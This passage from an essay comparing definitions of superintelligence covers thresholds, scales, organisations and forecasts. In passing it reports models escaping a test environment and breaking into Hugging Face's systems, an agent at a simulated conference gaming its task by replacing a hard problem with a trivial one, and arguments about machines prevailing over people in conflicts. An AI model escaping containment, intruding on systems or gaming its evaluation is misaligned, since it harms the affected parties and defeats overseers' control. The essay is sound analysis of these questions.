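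$$s_{\text{ASI}}-s_{\text{best}}=2\,(s_{\text{best}}-s_{\text{median}})$$

The median is at 0, so the machine has to be three times as far above the median as the best person is. If the best person is one in a million, or about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, the machine has to be about 14.3 standard deviations above it. On a bell curve, only about one person in 5 × 10⁴⁵ would be that good.

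To illustrate the margin, suppose that ratings in a chess-like game follow a bell curve, with the median professional at 2,300 and the champion at 2,850. The champion leads by 550 points, so the machine must lead the champion by twice that, or 1,100 points, which gives it a rating of 3,950. Each 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the machine would be a favourite against the champion at about 560 to 1, which seems a fair reading of "greatly".

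The threshold depends on the size of the comparison group. The best of 100 people is about 2.3 standard deviations above the median, which puts the threshold at about 7.0 instead of 14.3. AI Futures keeps the threshold from varying between large and small professions by comparing the machine with everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, as if they had all trained professionally for the task.

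AI Futures also makes "virtually all" more precise. If an ASI were sent back to the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at this level of superiority.

The formula works badly where ability has a limit. Suppose no human brain could repeat more than 30 digits after hearing them once, and a machine can repeat 31. That one-digit lead puts the machine ahead of every possible person, so its percentile is 100 and the formula places it infinitely far above the median. The opposite happens if people can reach the highest possible score. If one person in ten million makes no mistakes on a task, a perfect machine can't get beyond about 5.2 standard deviations above the median, so it fails a threshold of 14.3. Tasks like this would have to be among the exceptions.

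Nobody can sample parallel Earths either, so a tester would have to guess the shape of the bell curve far beyond the level of any person who has ever lived. The formula therefore gives "greatly" a precise meaning, but not one that is easy to test.

### A lead of two standard errors

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, chose a margin that testers can calculate from ordinary test results. His scale runs from fixed automation to superintelligence. The tester sorts tasks into families, scores each task from 0 to 1, and compares the AI system with teams of experts or the best existing automated systems. The system's margin in a family is

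$$m=\frac{q_A-q_H}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here q_A is the system's average score, q_H is the average score of its rivals, σ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between their scores, and n is the number of tasks. The denominator is the *standard error*, a measure of how far the average difference is likely to be off by chance. To count as superintelligent, a system must have an m that reaches a published threshold in every family. Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2.

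Because the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, a tiny lead can pass. The table assumes that σ is 0.1.

| Average lead | Tasks in the family | Standard error | Margin m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 5 | 0.045 | 1.8 | Fails |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.02 | 0.5 | Fails |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.005 | 2 | Passes |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 0.0005 | 2 | Passes |

A system that averages 0.601 against the experts' 0.600 therefore passes if the family has 40,000 tasks, while one that leads by 0.08 fails if the family has only five, the smallest number Chojecki's rules allow. The margin measures how sure the tester can be that the system is ahead, but Good and Bostrom wanted to know how far ahead it is. A tester could test for both by choosing a minimum lead, such as 0.2, and requiring the system's lead to exceed it by two standard errors.

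Chojecki's five other conditions make his definition harder to meet. One requires the system's overall score to rise two large steps above the AGI level. In his example, each step divides the gap to a perfect score by about 2.7, so a system that started at 0.90 would have to reach about 0.986. But this condition compares the system with the AGI level, not with people. Testers can also set the top mark for each part of the overall score at the performance of an expert team. Any higher result is reduced to that mark, so the score can't measure how far the system has surpassed the experts.

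Another condition requires the system to keep adding new tools and improving itself. A machine that far surpassed everyone at everything but had stopped changing would not meet this condition, although it would be ultraintelligent by Good's definition.

### One weak domain

A machine that far surpasses every person in 19 of 20 domains but is worse than an ordinary adult in the other one would count as superintelligent under some definitions but not others.

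| Definition | Does the machine qualify? |
|---|---|
| Good | No, if the weak domain includes any intellectual activity |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Probably, unless he named the weak domain, as he did social skills |
| Bostrom, 2009 | No, if the weak domain is significant |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Probably |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Yes, if it still beats everyone at most tasks |
| AI Futures | Yes, if the weakness affects no more than 5% of remote jobs |
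| Chojecki | No, if the weak domain is a task family |

Burnell and colleagues have no category for superintelligence, but a machine that fell below the median in a whole faculty would have the weakest of their three profiles. A narrower weakness might not show up. If a tester averages the results of 20 equally weighted problem-solving tasks, a machine that scores 100% on 19 and zero on one still gets 95%. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a version of Chojecki's scale, avoids this by scoring a system by its worst result on any set of tests in a family.

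When a definition allows exceptions, whether a machine counts as superintelligent can depend on how someone divides the domains. If a machine trails humans only in visual art, and the list has "art" as one of 20 domains, the machine is ahead in 95% of them. If the list instead splits art into painting, sculpture, photography, design and animation, the same machine is ahead in 19 of 24 domains, or 79%.

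AI Futures partly avoids this problem by counting jobs. A machine that can't compose music would fail at few remote jobs, while one that can't remember last week's instructions would fail at many. But very few people design AI systems for a living, so a machine that is bad at it could easily meet the 95% requirement. It would be superintelligent by this definition but unable to start the intelligence explosion that Good expected.

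## Surpassing one person or a whole organisation

Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with one person at a time, but no single person can design an airliner. Suppose the job would take 10,000 years of work by an engineer as good as any alive, and a machine works ten times as fast. The machine would need 1,000 years, while a company with 5,000 such engineers would need two, if the work divides evenly. So a machine can far surpass every engineer at a company and still be much slower than the company as a whole.

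According to Genewein and colleagues, organisations have this advantage because their members can specialise and work on many parts of a problem at once. They point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food. An organisation is therefore a much higher standard than Good's, and in June 2026 they used it to define ASI. They chose it because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and they didn't want to have to decide whether that is one machine or many.

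### The definitions in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as one person, meaning that it performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with "Competent AGI", the second level in the scheme by Morris and colleagues, although that level uses the median of skilled adults. The two medians can differ greatly for a skill like speaking Finnish, which most people don't have. By either standard, the first AGI will probably be superhuman at many tasks, because existing models already are.

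An ASI outperforms large groups of human experts across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. AlphaGo and AlphaFold don't qualify, since each is superhuman in only one domain. A system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks without exceeding them would fall between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but they don't give it a separate name.

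To illustrate the standard, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 years of work, equal to 5,000 careers of 40 years each. An ASI has to outperform the experts reliably in a tenth of the time or less, which means within one year.

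The group is an idealised one that represents the best that people recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether they all take part or leave the job to one member. Twenty thousand people would write a sonnet badly together, so the group would give that task to its best poet, and the ASI would have to outperform that poet. The standard therefore includes Good's comparison with the best individual, but it doesn't require the machine to be far better, as his definition does. A machine would pass if its sonnets were reliably a little better than the poet's and took a tenth of the time.

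The condition on speed can't apply to every task. A study that follows newborn children to the age of ten takes ten years, however intelligent the researcher is, unless a simulation can replace it. Genewein and colleagues list such waiting among the fundamental limits on any ASI, so these studies are presumably among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

### Why the experts have 2010 technology

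Human performance keeps rising because people's tools keep improving. In 2010, a biologist usually had to determine a protein's shape in a laboratory, but now a student can get a good prediction from AlphaFold. A group with every new AI tool could eventually build an ASI and give it the task. To prevent this, Genewein and colleagues limit the group to 2010 technology, and they consider ten years too short for it to build an ASI from there.

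That remark suggests that the experts are allowed to invent new tools during the ten years, which makes some tasks much harder for the ASI. A far smaller team built AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. If the task is to play Go, the experts could presumably build a similar program, and the ASI would have to beat it. If they weren't allowed to build tools, the ASI would only have to beat a person.

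A fixed date also becomes less informative with time. By 2050, an ordinary company with good software may routinely outdo a research field with the tools of 2010. A machine that passed the test would still have the same ability, but it might not be ahead of people at the time.

Genewein and colleagues considered a standard that needs no date. A system M would count as an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of people H:

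$$s(M)\approx s(M+H)$$

The group could always ignore the machine, so the joint result should be at least as good as anything people could achieve by themselves. A machine that meets this standard must therefore at least match the group, and it must also gain nothing from human help. A machine that outperforms an entire research field in a year, but does 10% better when a thousand mathematicians suggest ideas, would pass the test against the 2010 experts but fail this one.

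Good recalled the mathematician M. H. A. Newman suggesting in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". Good thought that in a partnership between people and machines, machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy and people in imagination. Under the alternative standard, a machine becomes an ASI when its human partner can no longer contribute anything.

Genewein and colleagues call this the "human obsolescence" definition and set it aside. It could be much harder to meet, because people could still use AI to extend their own abilities long after machines have overtaken research fields. The name can also mislead, because even if people could contribute nothing to an ASI's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

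### A continuum without a measurement

Genewein and colleagues keep their definitions informal because the Legg-Hutter score treats intelligence as a continuum, and they only need AGI and ASI to be far apart on it. They describe progress in AI as a rise in this hypothetical score but don't calculate it for a person, a company or a machine.

Taken literally, the score would give strange results for organisations because it doesn't account for speed. A person who never tired, forgot or died might eventually be able to do alone everything a company can do. If both would always choose the same actions, they would have the same score, even if the person took a thousand years over a decision that the company made in a week. But much of what organisations add is speed, which matters for the 2010 experts because they have a deadline. The score supports the claim that there is room for intelligence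 far above the human level, but it doesn't show how far above an individual a research field should rank.

Genewein and colleagues note that two agents with similar scores may also have very different abilities if they specialise in different tasks. A machine's score can therefore rise while the machine still loses to experts in many fields.

### Comparing a machine with a research field

The test against the experts isn't practical either, because nobody is going to employ 20,000 people for ten years to find out whether a machine outperforms them. Genewein and colleagues concede this and warn that people may not recognise an ASI when they have one, particularly if they give it only mundane tasks.

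Unsolved problems are a partial substitute, because a whole field has already had the chance to work on them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an unpublished model's results on 372 long-standing mathematical problems, some of which experts had failed to solve for decades. The same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours the month before, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reported that the October results covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking. The results took an average of about three hours' worth of computing with OpenAI's public models. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, so the model didn't need a large organisation of copies.

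A single agent can therefore do in hours what a field has not managed in decades, but that is weaker evidence than the imagined test would provide. Mathematicians had spread their effort over thousands of problems, and had never put tens of thousands of people on one of them for ten years. The choice of problems also favours the machine, because open problems are the ones the field has failed to solve, so new problems would make a fairer comparison. OpenAI's agents did no better than people had on roughly nine-tenths of the about 4,000 problems it tried. Even if they surpassed people in all of mathematics, that would cover only one domain.

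### A million copies of a human-level system

Suppose that AI models stop improving once a laboratory builds an AGI, and only the number of copies grows. The June version of *From AGI to ASI* contained a thought experiment of this kind, described by 一色 (2026) in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック*. Effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, because yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms multiply to about 11. At a tenfold rate, 1,000 AGIs become 100 million in five years. The question is whether 100 million AGIs together would still fall short of an ASI.

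Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of copies, each running orders of magnitude faster, would fall short. Genewein was more guarded in an essay that November. According to the Russian summary *Что будет после AGI* (2026), he wrote that more and faster agents might be enough for some forms of superintelligence but would not guarantee all the necessary abilities.

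Ordinary ability in large amounts can produce unusual results. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 operations in four and a half days. 一色 reports that Hugging Face concluded the methods were commonplace but the scale was different.

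How much a million copies could achieve depends on how well the task divides. Suppose the 20,000 experts need nine and a half years for work that divides perfectly, and half a year for steps that each depend on the one before. A million equally able copies, 50 times as many workers, would do the divisible part in about ten weeks and finish everything in just over eight months, within the one-year limit. If the dependent steps took a year and a half, even a billion copies would miss the limit. Running each copy ten times as fast would solve this if those steps consist of thinking, but not if they require waiting for an experiment.

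This calculation assumes that each copy is as able as an expert, but an AGI at the median human level may not be. A million average adults wouldn't find a proof that takes a great mathematician. A developer could, however, train one copy as a specialist, with many lifetimes of simulated experience, and then duplicate it, which a hospital can't do with its best surgeon. The duplicates would still be no better than the training allows. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether identical models can gain from cooperation as a varied group of people does.

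One of them, Alexander Lerchner, suspects that models trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones. In their example, a model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. They think a large collective might become an ASI even if this is true, but that is difficult to reconcile with their definition. If no copy can form a new concept, and exchanging ideas doesn't help, then even an enormously productive collective would fail at an important part of science that human research fields occasionally manage.

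### One machine or several

Good had already considered linked machines in 1962. He expected them to communicate so that they could act as one. This would give them an advantage over human committees, which rely on speech, a slow medium. If the machines communicated closely enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. He imagined the first American and Russian machines meeting at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and deciding to connect themselves into a single machine.

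Suppose that a million linked copies of an AI, none better than an average adult, can together far surpass any person at everything. Under Good's 1965 definition, they are ultraintelligent if they count as one machine, but not if each copy counts as a separate machine. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the whole collective with a human collective.

| System | Good, counting each copy | Good, counting linked copies as one | Genewein and colleagues |
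|---|---|---|---|
| Average copies that together far surpass every person at everything, but lose to research fields | Not ultraintelligent | Ultraintelligent | Not an ASI |
| The same copies, in numbers large enough to beat research fields in a tenth of the time | Not ultraintelligent | Ultraintelligent | ASI |
| One system far better than every person at everything, but worse than research fields | Ultraintelligent | Ultraintelligent | Not an ASI |

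The first two rows describe the same software and differ only in the number of copies. Under the 2026 definition, a model may therefore be part of an ASI if its owner can afford ten million copies but not if the owner can afford only ten thousand, so a tester who examines one copy can't tell whether the model is part of an ASI.

Fast communication may also not be enough to make many agents act as a single agent. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which Paglieri and colleagues had a group of agents prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Although the agents were in close contact, others denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott.

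Left to Solve, a website that a French student launched on 26 November 2026, hosts a much looser collective. Hundreds of agents belonging to different people choose open mathematical problems there and submit proofs for a computer to check. Within days the site reported 2,616 solutions, though Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* says that some agents proved incorrectly stated versions of the problems. No mathematician could match that volume. But if each agent works on its own problem, adding agents produces more solutions without making any problem easier to solve, so there is little reason to call them one machine.

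### Whether a large company already qualifies

Genewein and colleagues write that people combine into "superintelligent social and organizational entities", and they cite an argument that bureaucracies and markets are already a form of artificial intelligence. In that loose sense, any airline is superintelligent because it does what no individual could.

A company of people doesn't meet Good's definition, even if one ignores the requirement that it be a machine. At work that can't be divided, such as a game of chess, the company may do no better than its best employee, so even with the world champion on staff it may not far surpass the best person alive. *From AGI to ASI* excludes the company more directly, because its definition requires a machine to surpass the best group that anyone could assemble from the whole population. A company with the same tools can at most equal that group.

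A firm in 2026, however, can use AI systems that the experts of 2010 lacked, so it may well beat them at many tasks. As those systems improve, it could beat them at nearly all tasks. If it still needs its staff to do so, an organisation made up partly of people will have passed a test meant for machines. If the firm would do just as well without its staff, its AI is the ASI.

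## How Good's and Legg's definitions compare

Good and Legg made opposite choices on nearly every point in defining superintelligence, largely because they wanted their definitions for different purposes.

| | Good | Legg and Hutter |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or scale | Threshold | Scale |
| Compared with people? | Yes, with the best person at each activity | No |
| How to combine tasks | The machine must be far ahead at every one | Weighted sum |
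| Present ability or learning | Whatever the machine can do, however it came to do it | Reward from the first round on, so slow learning lowers the score |
| Purpose | To argue about what such a machine would lead to | To compare very different systems |

Good needed his definition for one step of an argument, in which a machine that surpasses people at everything leads to an intelligence explosion. He didn't need it to measure a dog's intelligence or rank two mediocre programs. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition they could use to compare people, dogs, flies, robots, chatbots and prediction algorithms. Even animals are hard to compare fairly. For example, rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so testing them with pictures may underestimate their intelligence.

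Legg and Hutter listed twelve properties that a good test or definition of machine intelligence should have, and rated eleven proposals against them. Good's definition was not among the eleven, and it would have done badly. It only classifies machines as ultraintelligent or not, so it gives no number and doesn't distinguish between systems below human level. It also uses people as the standard of comparison. These are serious faults in a measure of intelligence, but they do little harm to Good's argument. The Legg-Hutter score would serve that argument worse, because an agent can score highly without being any good at designing machines.

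### What follows from what

Suppose that agent π collects at least as much reward as agent ρ in every environment, and more in at least one. Then π has the higher total under any positive weights w, because no term in the difference is negative and at least one is positive:

$$\sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\,\bigl[V(\pi,\mu)-V(\rho,\mu)\bigr]>0$$

The converse is false, because an agent can have the higher total by leading in one heavily weighted environment while trailing in all the others. A higher total rules out trailing anywhere only if the agent has it under *every* set of positive weights. If the agent trailed in some environment, putting nearly all the weight there would reverse the result.

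An agent that did better than another in every environment would therefore score higher under any weights, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does so across all computable environments. For any two agents that ever act differently, each scores higher than the other under some weights, even if the two are AIXI and a program that does nothing. The argument above can apply only to a narrower set of environments.

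Good's definition concerns a narrower set of environments than Legg and Hutter's, with one for each human intellectual activity and rewards for doing that activity well. An ultraintelligent machine far outperforms every person in all of them. Fox infers that such a machine must also be generally intelligent, since it has intelligence in every intellectual domain, but this is generality by human standards. Legg and Hutter's class also contains endlessly many games with meaningless symbols and arbitrary rules, and Good's definition doesn't cover how well the machine does at those.

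The environments outside H can outweigh everything inside it. Suppose the machine leads the best person by at least d throughout H and trails by at most t elsewhere. If the total weights of the two groups are W_H and W_R, the machine is sure to have the higher score only if

$$d\,W_H>t\,W_R$$

Even if d is 1, its largest possible value, the condition can fail when t is also 1, unless human activities carry more than half of the total weight. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, human activities probably carry almost none of it, as the chess example showed. So it is logically possible for an ultraintelligent machine to score lower than a person.

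In practice this seems unlikely for most machines. Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game is arguably an intellectual activity, and a machine that far surpassed everyone at it should do well in many strange environments. The exception would be a collection of specialised programs. In 2003 the AI researchers Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed to count an agent as intelligent if and only if it does extremely well on every recognised intelligence test for people. This resembles Good's demand for success at everything. Legg and Hutter objected that a computer might pass with one program for shapes, another for number series and another for analogies, and be "next to useless" at anything else. Good's definition is harder to satisfy this way because it covers all intellectual activities rather than a fixed set of tests, but any examiner can check only a finite number of them.

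### Two machines that divide the definitions

The toy case with three environments, weighted 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, shows that the definitions can disagree in both directions. Suppose only the second and third environments are human intellectual activities, and the first is a simple game with buttons and lights. Suppose also that one person holds the best human result in all three, and that "far" means a lead of at least 0.3.

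| | First (1/2) | Second (1/4) | Third (1/8) | Legg-Hutter score | Passes Good's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | – |
| Machine A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.71 | No |
| Machine B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Machine C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.39 | Yes |

Machine B is superior on both definitions. Machine A has a much higher score than the best person but isn't ultraintelligent, because it does worse than the person in the third environment. Machine C is ultraintelligent, since it leads by 0.4 and 0.35 in the two human activities, yet its score is lower than the person's because it loses more by failing at the button game than it gains from both activities together.

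The disagreements about A and C have different causes. If we drop the button game, the totals become 0.34 for C, 0.26 for A and 0.20 for the person. C now outscores the person, so the disagreement about C came entirely from counting an environment that Good would have ignored. But A still outscores the person despite failing Good's test, because a sum lets strength at one activity make up for weakness at another. Restricting the measure to tasks of human interest, an option that Genewein and colleagues mention, would therefore remove only the disagreement about C.

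Machine A is an ordinary jagged system. Machine C looks stranger because it outdoes everyone at difficult work but fails at a simple game. A system that had learned everything from human work might be like that if it were poor at learning from rewards alone. People may be a milder case because, as Legg and Hutter point out, much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses.

Agents can also be compared by a vote among environments, rather than by requiring a lead everywhere or adding up rewards. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) has each environment vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward there. Under a simple majority, A beats the person by two votes to one, and so does C. A and C tie, with one vote each and one abstention, although their scores differ by 0.32. A vote ignores the size of a lead, which is what Good meant by "far". Alexander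 uses a more elaborate rule than a majority to decide which groups of environments win. He proves general theorems about such comparisons, but leaves open whether they hold for more practical measures.

### Looking for Good's threshold on Legg's scale

Ultraintelligence doesn't begin at a particular Legg-Hutter score, as the toy case shows. Any cut-off low enough to include Machine C, which scores 0.39, also includes the best person and Machine A, which doesn't qualify as ultraintelligent.

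A very high cut-off could at least guarantee that every machine above it passes Good's test. In the toy case, a perfect total is 0.875. A machine that scores more than 0.8625 falls short of that by less than 0.0125, so it must have scored more than 0.9 in both human activities, which is enough to pass. But this cut-off excludes Machine B, which passes Good's test comfortably. The cut-off also has to be closer to a perfect total when an activity has less weight. To guarantee good results in an environment with a 1,000-bit program, it would have to be within about 10⁻³⁰¹ of a perfect total.

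One could instead set the cut-off somewhat above the best person's score and accept a few misclassifications. But nobody knows what people would score. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) wrote in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that every AI system of the time was less intelligent than people by this definition, because each could achieve goals only in a narrow domain. That is plausible for a program that plays only board games but less obvious for a simple general-purpose learner, and they cite no measurement of either.

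Hutter had been less sure six years earlier. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he asked whether people are far below the top of the scale or already close to it. Behaviour that once seemed irrational often makes sense once an observer identifies the right goal, so people might be nearly optimal at achieving their goals. Hutter doubted this but said he couldn't rule it out. If it were true, a machine that outscored everyone could still be only slightly ahead.

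Even if someone measured the human score, "far" would have no fixed meaning on the scale. Hutter considers replacing an intelligence score I with

$$\frac{1}{1-I}$$

This keeps every agent in the same order but stretches the top of the scale, so that 0.9 becomes 10 and 0.99 becomes 100. Suppose that "far" means twice the best person's score. On the original scale, a machine would then need 0.9, more than the highest possible total in the toy case. On the stretched scale, the person's 0.45 becomes 1.82, so the machine needs 3.64, or about 0.73 on the original scale. Machine B now qualifies, and Machine A just misses. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because an increase of 0.001 seems like a tiny improvement wherever it occurs. This argument relies on intuition, which was also the only basis for Good's "far".

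The gaps between agents' scores also depend on the reference machine. A machine that gives nearly all the weight to the environment with two doors puts every score close to 0 or 1. Leike and Hutter build another, for agents with a limited lifetime, on which all agents tie.

### A scale with a ceiling

The Legg-Hutter scale has a maximum, which is AIXI's score. Good's definition sets a minimum for ultraintelligence but no upper limit on machine intelligence.

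*Can Intelligence Explode?* illustrates an upper limit on intelligence with worlds that contain only one game. In a world of noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake is as intelligent as anyone can be, and a faster computer would not make that player more intelligent. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end. No existing computer can do this, so chess programs can keep improving without reaching the limit. Hutter suggests that the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player.

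Legg writes that an upper limit on intelligence would, at face value, make an intelligence explosion impossible. He doesn't consider this decisive, because small gains in score near the limit might have large effects. Whether a machine could meet Good's definition depends on how far people are from the limit. If the best people were already close to perfect at some intellectual activity, no machine could far surpass them at it, so none could be ultraintelligent unless the definition excluded that activity.

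In a more exotic case that Legg and Hutter mention, someone proves that no feasible machine can exceed a certain score, and people then exceed it. The human mind would then have to contain something that no computer can reproduce. That would be evidence against the possibility of building Good's machine, though not quite proof, because a machine like C can pass his test with a lower score than a person.

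### Is AIXI ultraintelligent?

Legg's thesis describes AIXI as "a theoretical model of a super intelligent agent". Strictly, AIXI doesn't meet Good's definition because it isn't a machine, and Good was thinking of something that engineers could build and switch on. Hutter's survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm, since it is only *limit-computable*. This means a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody could be sure at any point that it had settled.

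If somebody could build AIXI, it would certainly fail to meet Good's definition at first, because it starts with no knowledge of any particular world. It would lose to a bilingual child at translation and to a beginner at chess. But Good didn't expect his own machine to start out knowledgeable either. He thought an instructor would teach it much as people teach a child, and that it would need ordinary language to learn quickly. A fair test would examine AIXI after a similar education. Similarly, according to Genewein and colleagues, a fair comparison with a trained language model would give AIXI the same data.

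An educated AIXI would be very good at prediction. Leike and Hutter explain that when Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence generated by a deterministic computable rule, the number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. If a million-bit program generates the sequence, the method makes at most on the order of a million mistakes, even over trillions of symbols.

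Good's test also covers activities that require the agent to act, where the guarantees are much weaker. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's exposition of the theory, states that no comparable bound can hold for any agent whose actions affect what happens next. With a badly chosen reference machine, AIXI may explore too little, so it could keep using a mediocre proof method without discovering a better one.

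Researchers can reduce this problem by making the agent explore more. Meulemans and colleagues mention one method, *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, favoring more probable ones, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again, so it sometimes tries actions that look unpromising. But exploration can be dangerous. According to Leike and Hutter, an agent called BayesExp, which explores enough to approach the best possible average performance in every computable environment, has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

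Extra exploration could make an agent more likely to eventually surpass people at every activity, but it usually lowers the agent's Legg-Hutter score and can't raise it above AIXI's. The agent most likely to meet Good's definition may therefore not be the one with the highest Legg-Hutter score.

Good's machine has to surpass only people, not every specialised program, so AIXI isn't disqualified merely because it doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. With a sensible reference machine, a good education and time to practise, AIXI would probably far surpass people at any activity where that is possible. Legg calls AIXI super intelligent because it learns to behave optimally in a wide variety of environments. This is good evidence of generality, but no theorem shows that AIXI would far surpass people at every activity Good's definition covers.

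If AIXI did qualify, it would be an exception to Good's remark that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, because no machine that AIXI designed could have a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI.

### Who would win a conflict

Everitt and colleagues argue that the Legg-Hutter score "measures what matters for control", because a more intelligent agent has more control over whatever relates to its goals. They write that if two agents with significantly different scores have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed and the other will fail. They conclude that if machines keep becoming more intelligent and don't share human goals, the machines will probably at some point achieve their goals at the expense of people's. They don't prove the claim about conflict or cite any experiment that tests it.

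An agent with a higher score can lose a conflict to one with a lower score, because the score is an average over all environments and a conflict takes place in a particular one. Legg and Hutter rank a simple learning agent above Deep Blue, but Deep Blue would beat it at chess. In the toy case, Machine A scores 0.71 and the best person scores 0.45, but the person has the advantage if they compete over something that depends on the third environment.

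The word "typically" allows for exceptions, so the claim may be about the average conflict. Suppose each conflict takes place in an environment drawn at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the agent that would earn more there on its own wins. Machine A then beats the person six times out of seven. But an agent can win most of its conflicts with a rival that has a much higher average score. For example, an agent that earns 0.6 in environments with 60% of the weight, and nothing in the rest, averages 0.36. A rival that earns 0.5 everywhere averages 0.5 but loses 60% of their conflicts.

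The reward an agent earns alone may also be a poor guide to how it would do in a direct contest. Legg and Hutter score every agent from the same starting position in each environment, but opponents in a real conflict start from different positions. A grandmaster who gives up a queen before the first move can lose to a much weaker player, and a machine whose opponents control its electricity supply has a similar handicap.

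An agent's speed relative to its environment also matters, but the Legg-Hutter score leaves it out because the environment waits for the agent to act. *Can Intelligence Explode?* points out that speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. The agent's decisions needn't get worse, since it receives more information before each one. In a conflict, however, the faster environment includes the opponent, who can make several moves for each of the agent's.

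The best argument for the claim is that serious conflicts are rarely confined to one game. A side that is losing in the market can go to court, and if it is losing there too, it can try to change the law. Deep Blue would lose its advantage over the simple learner as soon as the contest moved away from chess. An agent that does well in a wide range of environments has more chances to find a contest it can win. So the claim is plausible for a long, open-ended conflict between agents whose abilities differ greatly in the kinds of environment where they actually meet, but Legg and Hutter's weights don't pick out those environments.

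In his 2012 paper, Hutter also suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in score might sometimes decide which of them survives or gains power, much as a split second decides a race. He calls this an "admittedly weak analogy". But if a small gap can be decisive even though a large one can be irrelevant, the size of the gap doesn't reliably predict which agent will win.

Good's definition is more useful for predicting a conflict between a machine and one person. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better at planning, persuasion, and every other intellectual activity that the person could use against it. Machine C would have this advantage despite its low score on Legg's measure. The machine could still lose, because the person might have allies or be able to switch it off. If two ultraintelligent machines were in conflict, Good's definition would not indicate which was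 stronger.

### The best case for each definition

Good's definition is most useful when people need to know whether they still outperform a machine at anything. If a company announces that it has built an ultraintelligent machine, a poet who writes better than the machine can refute the claim, and nobody has to agree on weights or a reference machine first. If a machine is like A, people can still catch its mistakes in some kind of work. They would want to know that before handing the work over, and an average of 0.71 doesn't show it.

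The definition also focuses on activities that affect people. A machine's ability to beat everyone at an arbitrary button game may matter to a theory of intelligence, but much less to someone deciding whether to trust the machine to run a hospital.

Legg and Hutter's measure is most useful for judging how much better one system is than another. A threshold gives the same result until some machine crosses it. Legg and Veness point out, about another pass-or-fail test, Turing's imitation game, that a continuous measure is more informative about gradual progress. Legg and Hutter close their paper by quoting W. L. Johnson, who asked in 1992 for a way to judge whether one program was more intelligent than another, so that researchers could tell whether they were making progress. Legg and Hutter also argue that a high score would be valuable even if nobody called it intelligence, because an agent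 that earned it would do well in most simple and moderately complex environments.

The formula's precision is another advantage. Legg and Hutter hoped that critics would be as exact as they had been. Leike and Hutter later proved how far the ranking depends on the reference machine, so anyone who wants to repair the measure knows where to start. Good's phrase "far surpass" is too vague for a similar proof.

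Good's approach is better for deciding whether a machine is superintelligent. Superintelligence is a comparison with people, and the Legg-Hutter score can't provide that comparison while the human score is unknown. Genewein and colleagues similarly define ASI by comparison with groups of experts and use the score only as theoretical background. Good's approach stops being useful once machines have passed the threshold, because his definition doesn't distinguish between two machines that both far surpass everyone, even if they differ more from each other than the weaker one does from people.

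## What the choice of definition does to forecasts

Good's first dated forecast gave a single year for a chain of events. In his 1962 essay, he wrote that his guess for "when all this will come to pass" was 1978. "All this" ranged from the first machine as able as Newton to an explosion in science, and may have included the merger of the first American and Russian machines. The forecast therefore doesn't show how far apart he expected these events to be.

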